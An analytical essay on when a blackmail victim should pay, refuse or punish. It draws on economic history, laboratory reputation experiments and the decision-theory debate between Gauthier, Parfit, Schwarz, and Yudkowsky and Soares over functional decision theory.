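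To deter threats, the punishment must be large enough to leave the blackmailer with no gain. If Bob pays with probability q, and Alice drops the matter whenever he refuses, a threat is worth qD to her on average. A punishment of size h that reaches her with probability s removes this gain when sh is at least qD, so the more reliably Bob refuses, the less he needs to punish. If he always pays and always manages to punish, $1,000 is enough. If he always pays but can trace only half of his blackmailers, he has to inflict $2,000, which is what the button does. If he never pays, Alice has nothing to gain, and even a small punishment means she loses on average by threatening him.

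A real victim has to guess most of these quantities. He seldom knows how much the blackmailer hoped to make or has spent, and it is hard to put a figure on the effect of a lawsuit or of telling her friends what she did. If Bob pays some blackmailers and punishes others, the next one may hear only that he sometimes pays.

Businesses have invested in punishment of this kind. In *Predation and its rate of return*, Genesove and Mullin (2006) studied the American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated its industry between 1887 and 1914. By comparing prices with costs, they show that the price wars after two large entries were predatory, meaning that the company gave up profit to hurt its rivals. It did this only when the cost to itself was relatively small. The clearest benefit was that entrants and small competitors later sold out to it more cheaply, which Genesove and Mullin attribute to its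 stronger reputation as a willing predator. They are less sure that the predation discouraged other firms from building new capacity.

The sugar company collected much of the benefit itself because every newcomer had to face it, whereas a blackmail victim may be one of many. Suppose that Alice and others like her choose among 100 people and can't tell which of them would punish. If Bob pays $1,000 to press his button and this prevents $9,000 worth of demands, his own share of the saving is $90. The other 99 would like somebody to punish Alice, but each has the same reason to leave it to someone else. This is an argument for having the police and the courts punish blackmailers at public expense. If blackmailers know exactly who punishes, Bob keeps more of the benefit, but some of it may come from blackmailers targeting his neighbours instead.

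### Reputation in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested whether people build reputations in this way, though in milder situations than blackmail. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) reports an experiment with a lending game of eight rounds. In each round, a lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or keeps the money. The experimenters set the payoffs so that most borrowers earned more by keeping the money and a few earned more by repaying. In theory, borrowers who gain by keeping the money should repay in the early rounds, to pass for the other kind, and default more and more often towards the end.

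After many repetitions, play was roughly like that, except that borrowers repaid more often, and for longer, than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by supposing that lenders already assumed an extra 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay. This is close to Kreps and Wilson's idea of a small doubt, except that the participants supplied some of the doubt themselves.

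But the explanation did not hold up well. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. No homemade suspicion of the kind Camerer and Weigelt described could explain the change.

The chain-store game is closer to blackmail, since the reputation at stake is for resisting. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had one monopolist face a series of entrants over eight periods. "Weak" monopolists, who would have earned more in any single period by giving in, often fought all the early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had included no "strong" monopolists for them to imitate. People evidently fight to build a reputation, but Jung and colleagues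 rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's specific predictions.

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs to test whether the number of entrants matters. A weak defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for giving in and 70 for fighting. Entrants knew that one defender in three was committed to fighting. Each defender met either four or eight entrants, and played the whole series four times. In a single-round version, weak defenders fought only 8% of the time, so few of them seem to have enjoyed fighting for its own sake.

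In theory, weak defenders facing eight entrants in turn should always fight any of the first three who enter, so those three should stay out. But most weak defenders gave in to the first entrant, in both the four-entrant and eight-entrant games. Defenders who faced eight had more to gain from a reputation, yet they fought the first entrant less often than those who faced four. Entrants also expected defenders to give in, and more than 80% of first entrants in the four-entrant game came in, compared with the predicted rate of about 36%. Some defenders considered only the current round, including one who advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time".

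Defenders who fought benefited, because entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender who had backed down before than one who never had. From the third round on, defenders who had never backed down deterred many entrants. Weak defenders learned to fight earlier as they repeated the series, but by the end, about half of those who faced eight entrants still gave in to the first. Many also kept fighting until the second-to-last round, well after fighting had stopped being worthwhile.

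These defenders lost 140 points by giving in, compared with being left alone, and 230 by fighting. Their equivalent of D/L is therefore about 0.61, six times Bob's. The experiments show that people can build a reputation for toughness when they lose about 1.6 times as much by fighting as by giving in, though they are slow to start. Someone who would lose ten times the demand by refusing has much less reason to try.

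### Secret payments and last encounters

One participant in Tingley and Walter's four-entrant game recommended fighting three times and then giving in, because in the fourth period "no one's going to see the results of your action". The same reasoning applies to any private payment. If Bob can pay Alice without anyone finding out, he keeps his reputation and his secret for $1,000. Alice can see this too, so even a public record of always refusing and punishing gives her little reason to think that he will refuse an offer to settle quietly.

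Alice also has her own reasons to keep the payment quiet, since it is evidence of a crime and might attract other blackmailers to Bob. So onlookers learn little from never having heard that Bob paid anyone. A public announcement that he never pays is equally weak evidence, because a man who intended to pay in secret would make the same announcement. But Bob can't rely on Alice's silence, and she will know that he paid. If she might come back or talk, part of the argument for refusing still holds.

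A refusal can go unnoticed too. If Alice drops the matter, nobody hears that she made a demand. If she posts the letters, Bob's employer reads them but may never learn that he refused one. To gain a reputation for refusing, Bob has to tell people about the blackmail, which draws attention to what he wanted to hide. A government that refuses a public ransom demand for a hostage doesn't have this problem. Reputation is therefore a stronger reason to refuse in kidnapping and tribute than in blackmail over secrets.

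The argument from reputation also doesn't cover a victim's last encounter. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary victim still pays the final blackmailer and may pay several before him. A man about to retire, whom nobody will have reason to threaten again, has no use for a reputation, however well he has guarded it. If he receives a last demand in private, he loses L by refusing and D by paying, and no later blackmailer learns from his choice.

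## The case for refusing even in a single secret encounter

Some philosophers and decision theorists think that a man about to retire should refuse even one last blackmail demand made in private. Nothing that happens afterwards can justify this refusal, but they judge an act by the disposition or plan behind it. If blackmailers can predict how a man will respond, he may do better on the whole if he is disposed to refuse. In their view, that makes it rational to refuse even on the occasion when refusing ruins him.

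### Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

The philosopher David Gauthier took this position in a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence. A country may be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliation would be pointless and suicidal after the attack. Gauthier argued that if forming the intention is rational, so is acting on it. By the same reasoning, if a disposition to ignore threats deters blackmailers, it is rational to ignore a threat that someone makes anyway.

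David Lewis replied in *Devils Bargains* that there is no puzzle if retaliating would do some good when the time came, for instance because the country had staked its reputation on it. The puzzle arises only in cases like the retiring man's. Lewis disagreed with only one small part of Gauthier's paper, the step from a rational intention to a rational act, but both considered it the vital part.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks the same step with an example from earlier in the debate. Two people live on a desert island and can't hide their intentions from each other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats, which should work because the bomber can see that he has changed. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless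 he gets a coconut. Here D is one coconut and L is death. Parfit thinks that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would not be rational to ignore this one.

Gauthier at first accepted that the victim should ignore the threat. According to Parfit, he later retreated to the weaker principle that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. On that principle, the victim may hand over the coconut, since the disposition is about to get him killed. Parfit responded by changing the story so that the disposition had saved the victim's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving in no longer means slavery. The disposition has still done him more good than harm, so even on the weaker principle he should keep the coconut and die.

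Gauthier could avoid this result by counting only dispositions that are still useful at the moment of acting. But he also wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises, and he would lose that argument, because being trustworthy helps a person while negotiating an agreement but is often a burden when the time comes to keep it.

Parfit agrees that someone who cares only about his own interests should acquire useful dispositions if he can, including a disposition to ignore threats. He denies only that acting on such a disposition is always rational. In a case he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane and so immune to threats. Taking the drug is rational. But if he then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, it is hard to call that rational just because taking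 the drug was.

He also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument for his theory. Gauthier began from the standard view, on which an act is rational if it is likely to be best for the agent, and claimed that this view implies we should replace it with his own. But the two views conflict, so Gauthier's is false if the standard view is true, and if the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

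### Gauthier's revision and the punishment rule

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts with promises. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The farmer is about to sell up and retire, so once he has had his neighbour's help, he will gain nothing by returning it. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the farmer really means to help him back. But the farmer can't sincerely promise to do something he expects to have sufficient reason not to do, so if he judges each act by its own consequences, he will harvest alone.

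Gauthier concludes that the farmer should base his decision on whole courses of action. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be the most profitable course, but nobody can plan to do that, because planning to break an assurance makes it insincere. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it.

The revised theory treats failed threats differently from promises. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises it, acting on an intention is never rational if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never had it, so forming such an intention is never rational either. The farmer who returns the help passes this test, because he is still better off than if he had harvested alone, but a country that retaliates after its deterrent has failed does not.

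Bob can end up worse off by following the punishment rule in a single encounter. Suppose he resolves to press the button that costs Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000 if she threatens him. If she threatens him anyway, pressing the button leaves him $1,000 worse off than if he had made no resolution. The refusal rule also fails when Alice is certain to post the letters if he refuses, because refusing costs him $10,000 and he would otherwise have paid $1,000.

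The result may change if one resolution covers several blackmailers. Suppose Bob's resolution has already deterred two people who would each have demanded $1,000. He can pay Alice, press the button and still be $1,000 better off than if he had never made the resolution. If he refuses her, the resolution must have deterred ten such people to leave him $1,000 better off. But this argument is open to Parfit's objection about the rescue party. Bob keeps those savings whatever he does now, so it is unclear why they should favour losing more money.

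### Mechanical Blackmail

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of their theory, FDT. They go further than Gauthier by holding that a victim should sometimes refuse even when the threat has been made, the harm is certain and nobody will ever know. Their main example is Mechanical Blackmail.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. When it starts, the program notifies the victim by letter.

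Bob could hope that Alice was bluffing, but a program that is already running will carry out the threat automatically. If the victim refuses, the chance of disclosure is 100%, far above the critical risk, D/L, of 0.1%.

Under CDT, the victim takes the running program as given and compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, so he pays. He also pays under EDT, because the letter has already arrived and learning that he had paid would be much better news than learning that he had refused. The blackmailer can foresee both decisions, so she can safely threaten people who follow either theory.

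FDT differs in how it treats a prediction made by accurately working through the chooser's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when people imagine choosing differently, they should imagine a different prediction too. The choice and the prediction match much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link "subjunctive dependence".

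All three theories can use the same formula. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o),

which adds up the value U of each possible outcome o, weighted by its probability in an imagined situation where one does a. The theories differ over how to construct that situation. Under EDT, one takes what one knows and adds the news that one did a. Under CDT, one changes the act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed. Under FDT, one changes the output of one's decision procedure and everything that depends on that output, including any accurate prediction of it.

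A victim who follows FDT therefore compares two imagined histories. In one, his procedure gives "pay" as the response to such a letter, and the blackmailer foresees this, starts the program and gets $1,000. In the other, his procedure gives "refuse", and she foresees this and leaves him alone. He refuses because the second history is better for him. He reasons this way even while reading the letter, but if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, he will never receive one.

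### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

A plan to refuse costs nothing against a perfect predictor. Against a fallible one it has a price, because some refusers will receive threats by mistake. Let e be the error rate, the probability that the blackmailer wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse will pay. A person who plans to pay always receives the threat and loses D. A person who plans to refuse receives it with probability e and then loses L, for an average loss of e × L. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if

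e × L < D, or equivalently e < D/L.

In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing costs less on average than paying only if the error rate is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use a rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. Fiona, their imaginary follower of FDT, refuses at this rate, even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. They add that she would pay if the rate were 0.011%, which appears to be a misprint for 0.11%. At 0.011%, refusing would cost only $110 on average, so she would still refuse, whereas at 0.11% it would cost $1,100.

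At an error rate of 0.09%, the advantage of refusing is quite small, and a few people bear the whole cost. If a million people plan to pay, each loses $1,000, or $1 billion in total. If a million plan to refuse, 900 receive the letter by mistake and lose $1,000,000 each, or $900 million, and the rest lose nothing. Refusers lose $100 less on average. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for how much an outcome matters to someone. If losing $1,000,000 is more than a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000, as it would be for most people, then L is larger and the error rate has to be lower still for refusing to do better.

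*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an earlier case, Counterfactual Blackmail, in which the demand is much larger relative to the harm. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI trading system at least $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Because the demand is two thirds of the harm, refusing is the better plan even against a fairly poor predictor.

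| Case | Demand | Harm | Refusing is the better plan if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz's case, with ruin valued at $1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Alice and Bob, if she always posts the letters | $1,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 2 in 3 |

FDT thus supports refusing only if the blackmailer is accurate enough at predicting who will refuse. This condition is hardest to meet when the demand is trifling, which is where Kipling most wanted people to refuse. It is strict even in Mechanical Blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares use predictors who are right 99% of the time in several of their other examples, but if this blackmailer misjudged 1% of refusers, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, and FDT would recommend paying.

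These figures assume that payers always receive a threat. If the blackmailer overlooks some of them, paying costs less on average and the limit on e is lower. When she is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers, the limit is D/(D + L), which for Bob is one in eleven instead of one in ten. More generally, refusing is better when a refuser's chance of receiving a threat, divided by a payer's chance, is below D/L. If she threatens everyone regardless of what she expects them to do, the two chances are equal and FDT recommends paying, as CDT does.

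Both approaches compare a probability with D/L, the same ratio that sets the critical risk. Act by act, Bob refuses if p, the chance that Alice posts the letters after a refusal, is below D/L. Under FDT he refuses if e × p is below D/L, because his plan hurts him only if she both misjudges him and carries out the threat. If p is 50% and D/L is 10%, act-by-act reasoning favours paying, but FDT favours refusing as long as Alice misjudges fewer than one refuser in five. The two approaches disagree only when Bob believes the threat but also believes that Alice rarely threatens refusers like him.

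### Adding punishment to the plan

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss punishing blackmailers, but their method extends to it easily. Suppose Alice always posts the letters of anyone who refuses, and she can predict what Bob would do if threatened, with an error rate of e. She wants to avoid threatening people who would refuse, since posting the letters costs her $500, and people who would pay and then press the button, since she would gain $1,000 but lose $2,000. Bob has four possible plans.

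| Bob's plan | Average cost to him | At an error rate of 5% | At an error rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $10,000 × e | $500 | $2,000 |
| Refuse and press the button | $11,000 × e | $550 | $2,200 |
| Pay and then press the button | $2,000 × e | $100 | $400 |

Paying and then pressing the button is the cheapest plan at both error rates. It deters Alice as well as refusing does, and when she threatens by mistake it costs Bob $2,000 instead of $10,000. If punishing her costs him C, this plan beats simply paying whenever e is below D/(D + C), which is 50% here. Refusing beats simply paying only when e is below 10%. If the harm were $1,000,000, that limit would fall to 0.1%, while the limit for paying and punishing would stay at 50%. On these assumptions, FDT supports the punishment rule in a much wider range of cases than the refusal rule, and the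 best plan breaks the refusal rule every time a threat arrives.

But the plan works only if Alice can foresee the punishment as well as the payment. A blackmailer who considers only whether her victim will pay, like the one in Mechanical Blackmail, would write to Bob every time, costing him $2,000 each time. Paying must also end the danger. If the punishment angers Alice into posting the letters, the plan costs Bob $12,000 whenever she misjudges him, which is worse than refusing.

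Adding the button to a refusal is harder to justify. It makes each of Alice's mistakes cost Bob $11,000 instead of $10,000, so it has to reduce the number of mistakes by more than an eleventh. It might do so if Alice is often unsure whether people will pay, because with the button, writing is worthwhile for her only if the chance of payment is above five in seven, instead of one in three. But the button won't prevent mistakes she makes by confidently misreading people. In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim hardly needs a button, because refusing already costs the blackmailer $1,000,000.

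None of this makes secret punishment rational if we judge each act on its own or apply Gauthier's revised test. The case for punishing in a single secret encounter therefore depends on judging plans from the standpoint of someone not yet threatened.

### Resolutions that come too late to affect the prediction

CDT also favours planning to refuse if the victim can adopt the plan early enough. If Bob can bind himself before Alice predicts his response, doing so causes her to leave him alone. The theories disagree again when she already has the information she will use for her prediction. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher obtains the AI system's original program code. The system can then rewrite itself so that it can never pay, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

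Under CDT, the system declines the rewrite. The researcher will predict its behaviour from the old code, which nothing the system does now can causally affect. So, on CDT's reasoning, the rewrite can't prevent a threat and would only stop the system from paying if one came. Since refusing costs $50 million more than paying, the system might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it should reason differently, because the researcher is working out what a system with that code would do when offered the rewrite. If the system accepts, an accurate researcher will have predicted this and will make no threat.

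To refuse in both Counterfactual Blackmail and Retro Blackmail, a system must choose a whole policy and recognise that the same reasoning produces its own choice and the choice of the researcher's copy of it. A version of CDT that only chose whole policies would refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pay in Retro Blackmail, because it would treat the copy as independent of its own choice. UDT combines the two ideas, and Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier's 1994 paper as a forerunner of the idea of choosing policies.

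A human victim would face the equivalent if his blackmailer judged him from what she knew of him years ago. Suppose Alice knew Bob at school, and he resolves tonight never to pay her. His resolution can't change her old impression of him. It helps him, in the sense that matters under FDT, only if she knew him well enough then to foresee that he would one day make it, and few school friends know each other that well.

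### XOR Blackmail

EDT also goes wrong in a case where CDT does not. In Yudkowsky and Soares's XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who is never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. ("XOR" is the logical term for one or the other but not both.) The letter explains the arrangement.

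Once she has the letter, paying would prove that her house is sound, and refusing would prove that it has termites. Paying is much better news, so under EDT she pays. But if the chance of termites is q, a homeowner who would refuse loses $1,000,000 × q on average, while one who would pay loses that amount plus $1,000 × (1 − q), because she receives the letter and pays whenever the house is sound. She refuses under CDT because paying can't affect the termites, and under FDT because her decision affects only whether the letter comes.

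The loss can be large. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, an earlier version of this problem, the bad news is a company scandal that has a 0.4% chance of being real and would cost an investing AI system $150 million. The researcher who writes the letter asks for $100 million. A system that follows EDT would pay 99.6% of the time, so it would lose about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

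Despite the name, neither case is blackmail in the sense used here, because there is no threat. The homeowner's correspondent can't give her termites and doesn't offer to remove them. Refusing causes her no harm, so the demand-to-harm ratio is irrelevant, and she should refuse however little he asks for. The case is a reason to doubt EDT, but it doesn't support refusing real threats, since CDT gives the right answer here and still recommends paying in Mechanical Blackmail.

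### Whether the letter settles the matter

Schwarz raises the most direct objection to FDT, using the one-dollar case. He argues that a victim who already has the letter in his hand can no longer choose not to receive it. Defenders of FDT have answered this in several ways.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who follow CDT or EDT already agree that refusing is the best plan to have, because they would pay for a device that forced them to refuse. If it is rational to bind oneself to refuse, the argument goes, it is also rational to refuse without the device and save its cost. Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone, whatever their theory, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be odd if parents should hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

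Parfit's answer to Gauthier applies here too. He can agree that the daughter is better off with the disposition and still think she chooses badly when a letter reaches her by mistake. A commitment device also removes the option to pay, whereas someone who only acts as if he had tied up his money can still pay and save himself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is unlikely to be correct if it advises people to stop following it as soon as they can. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept that it can be rational to want one thing in advance and choose another when the time comes.

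Another reply is that the victim may not be able to tell whether the letter has really come. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent who refuses is acting as if it can't tell whether it is observing the threat or is merely part of the blackmailer's prediction. A commenter under Schwarz's post quoted a similar argument by the Less Wrong user dxu, who argued that a victim who refuses is probably only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculation. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical.

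The argument has some force if the blackmailer predicts by running an exact copy of the victim, because the copy would have the same experience of reading the letter. This might be true in Soares and Fallenstein's cases, in which a researcher has an AI system's code. But Alice bases her prediction on a general impression of Bob's character, which doesn't involve a copy of Bob wondering whether to pay.

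In 2022 another commenter argued that Schwarz had misdescribed what FDT recommends. If the blackmailer is fallible, the commenter said, FDT recommends paying when the demand is small enough relative to the threatened harm, so it already fits the intuition about that ratio on which Schwarz's case relies. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but replied that FDT could still forbid paying even $1 to a blackmailer who was highly, though not perfectly, reliable. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she would have to misjudge fewer than one refuser in a million. No human blackmailer is likely to be that good, so the case is a poor guide to how often FDT would give bad advice in practice. It is still a fair test of the principle behind the advice, which is what Schwarz objects to.

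### What counts as doing better

The main argument for FDT is that people who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. Refusers do better than payers only if one also counts the cases where no blackmail letter was sent. Schwarz accepts that this wider comparison makes sense, and says an engineer would make it when designing an agent to do well over its whole life. But the engineer would also have to know the agent's environment, because it would be unwise to build an agent that follows FDT if somebody set out to punish such agents.

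Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere, and limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, not on the theory behind the behaviour. This allows for a blackmailer who threatens anyone she expects to pay, but not one who looks for followers of FDT and harms them for following it. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than its rivals, but they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, Fiona, who follows FDT, always loses under a rule that punishes everyone who acts as she would, while others may not, even though the rule seems to be about behaviour.

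Schwarz thinks the definition assumes what it should prove. A follower of CDT can say that the outcome of a blackmail case depends both on what the victim does and on whether the letter has arrived, which he cannot control. A follower of EDT can read "depends on" as a matter of evidence, and by that standard EDT will often do better. Schwarz sees no neutral reason to adopt the reading on which FDT wins.

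He also offers a case where he thinks FDT does worse than CDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, although he already exists and they will make him unhappy. CDT recommends that he have none, which leaves him happier.

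Defenders have disputed whether this comparison is fair. One commenter objected that the two men face different problems, because only the follower of FDT owes his existence to a father whose decision was tied to his own. Another argued that the father can't have faced the same choice, since the father's existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice. The example is contrived, but it uses the same step as refusing a threat that has already arrived. In both cases, the agent gives up something he could have because of a comparison with a history he knows did not happen.

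### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz's third, more technical complaint is about how Fiona decides what to do. She asks what would happen if FDT gave a different answer to her problem. But FDT is a mathematical function, so if it gives "refuse" for this problem, it can't give "pay", just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal anything other than 7336. Mathematicians who suppose something false to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If Fiona reasoned that way, she could conclude that paying would lead to any outcome.

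It is also unclear how much else the supposition should change. If Fiona imagines that FDT gives a different answer to this problem, she has to know whether its answers to other problems stay the same. Otherwise, she might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. Schwarz also doubts that beliefs revised in this way would still obey the ordinary rules of probability, as the expected utility formula requires.

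Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is presumably impossible. People also manage to reason about how their choices bear on what others predict. And if physical laws fix every event, a follower of CDT also considers acts that she could not have performed. Schwarz rejects the comparison with CDT, because a follower of CDT can imagine a mathematically possible world in which both her reasoning and her act are different. In 2022 he still described FDT as only a sketch, whereas CDT and EDT have precise formulations.

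The gap matters less for blackmail than for the theory as a whole. Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Bob can then ask how often Alice threatens people who would pay and how often she threatens people who would refuse, without supposing anything about mathematics. The comparison with D/L requires only those two rates. But this change doesn't answer Schwarz's first objection, since a man who has already received the letter can still ask why those rates should matter to him.

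## The case for relying on pride and anger

So far Bob has cared only about money. He has compared $1,000 with $10,000, and has refused only because of later blackmailers or what Alice could foresee. But many people would hate to hand Alice the money, and CDT allows for any preference, including a preference not to submit. If Bob hates submitting enough, refusing is the better act for him even in a single secret encounter, by the same kind of reasoning that favored paying when he cared only about money. If Alice can tell how much he hates it, she also has less reason to write.

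### How much submission would have to hurt

Let H be the most that Bob would give to avoid the humiliation of paying, on top of the payment itself. Paying then costs him D + H, and refusing still costs him p × L on average, so he does better by refusing when

H > p × L − D.

The table shows how large H must be when the letters would cost Bob $10,000.

| Alice's demand | If there is a 30% chance that she posts the letters | If there is a 50% chance | If she is certain to post them |
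|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,900 | $4,900 | $9,900 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| $4,000 | He refuses anyway | $1,000 | $6,000 |

If Alice is certain to post the letters, Bob has to mind the humiliation nine times as much as he minds losing the $1,000. Only feelings that depend on his choice count towards H. The letter may frighten and enrage him whatever he does, but those feelings don't favour either act.

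A smaller demand takes more pride to refuse, unless it is especially insulting. In Schwarz's one-dollar case, the victim would have to hate handing over a dollar about as much as being ruined.

A moderate amount of pride can be worse than none. If H is $4,000 and Bob is sure that Alice would post the letters, he still pays the $1,000, and the humiliation is as bad for him as losing another $4,000. His pride lowers the most he would pay from almost $10,000 to almost $6,000, but this doesn't help him when she asks for only $1,000. He is safe from every demand, however small, only if H is at least p × L.

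Ordinary vindictiveness is a separate motive, and it can support the punishment rule without supporting the refusal rule. Compared with paying, refusing costs Bob $9,000 and leaves Alice $1,500 worse off, because she misses the payment and spends $500 on posting the letters. He gives up $6 for every dollar she loses. If he pays and then presses his button, he gives up another $1,000 to destroy $2,000 of hers, or 50 cents for every dollar. So if hurting Alice by a dollar is worth more than 50 cents to Bob but less than $6, he will pay her and then punish her.

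### Emotions as guarantees

The economist Jack Hirshleifer summarized the central idea in the title of his essay *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Anger can guarantee a costly threat by making the person want to carry it out. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) credits Hirshleifer with suggesting that people's preferences can depend on what somebody else has just done. Bob may have no wish to hurt Alice on Monday but badly want to on Tuesday, after her letter arrives. This change can deter Alice only if she can foresee it.

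Another economist, Robert Frank, developed the idea in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen, the book's central premise is that moral feelings let people credibly commit to acts that would otherwise be irrational. Guilt can make a promise believable, just as anger makes a threat believable. Frank also suggested that making a promise can trigger this commitment.

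Schwarz relies on this idea in his answer to FDT. He observes that followers of FDT seldom face blackmail, but that the same is true of followers of CDT who have "a vengeful streak". If he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about what happens to others.

This answer moves the disagreement from how Bob should choose to what he should want. CDT takes his desires as given, so it can't show that H ought to be $9,000. Someone who thinks it's insane to be ruined over a dollar may think it's just as insane to prefer ruin. The refusal rule also becomes a rule only for proud people, because if Bob has no such pride when the letter arrives, he should still pay according to CDT.

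The demand-to-harm ratio, D/L, also limits when pride helps. If Alice always posts the letters of people who refuse, visible pride saves Bob money only when her error rate is below D/L, the same condition as for refusing under FDT. But a follower of FDT who learned that Alice misjudged one refuser in five would pay her $1,000, while a proud man would still refuse.

### How such motives could evolve

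Schwarz accepts that situations like blackmail were probably common in human evolution, and that this might seem to favour people who chose irrationally. He replies that evolution could instead have changed what people want. For a fuller account, he recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

Akdeniz and van Veelen explain the mechanism with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide €4, and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. If offers must be in whole euros, a responder who cares only about money will accept €1, so a proposer who reasons backward never offers more. But if the responder would rather both got nothing than take less than €2, and the proposer knows this, the proposer does best to offer €2. Rejecting an offer always costs the responder money, but she earns more because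 the proposer knows she would reject a low one.

This works only if others can detect the trait. Suppose nobody's pride shows. Alice needs better than a one-in-three chance of payment, so she will stop writing to strangers once two thirds of them would refuse. But that protects everybody equally, and when a letter comes, those without pride lose $1,000 by paying while the proud lose $10,000 by refusing. The proud would therefore do worse, and pride would become rarer until blackmail was profitable again. If Alice can recognise the proud and avoid them, only they are protected.

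According to Akdeniz and van Veelen, detection can be imperfect as long as committed people sometimes get better treatment because of their commitment, and this makes up for what they lose when they carry it out. Fakes are a greater difficulty. A man who looks proud but would secretly pay gets the protection without the risk, and the more such men there are, the less reason Alice has to believe anyone's looks. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect an endless tug of war between proposers, truly committed responders and pretenders. For pride to last, looking proud must be harder for a pretender than for someone who is proud.

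Faces may give some of this information. In the *Predictably Angry* experiment, researchers photographed responders before telling them about the ultimatum game they would play. Other people then saw pairs of photographs, each showing one responder who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted, and they guessed which was which better than chance. This is direct evidence that strangers can sometimes recognise the trait, but a blackmailer who writes from another country may have no photograph of the victim.

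People can also judge from someone's past conduct whether they will retaliate. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher in which proposers could sometimes see which offers a responder had accepted before. Responders held out for more when proposers could see this, so some were building a reputation, but they also rejected low offers when proposers could not see their record. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* presents a model in which retaliation evolves as a deterrent even though it lowers the retaliator's payoff, and even if learning about recent punishments lowers the learner's payoff.

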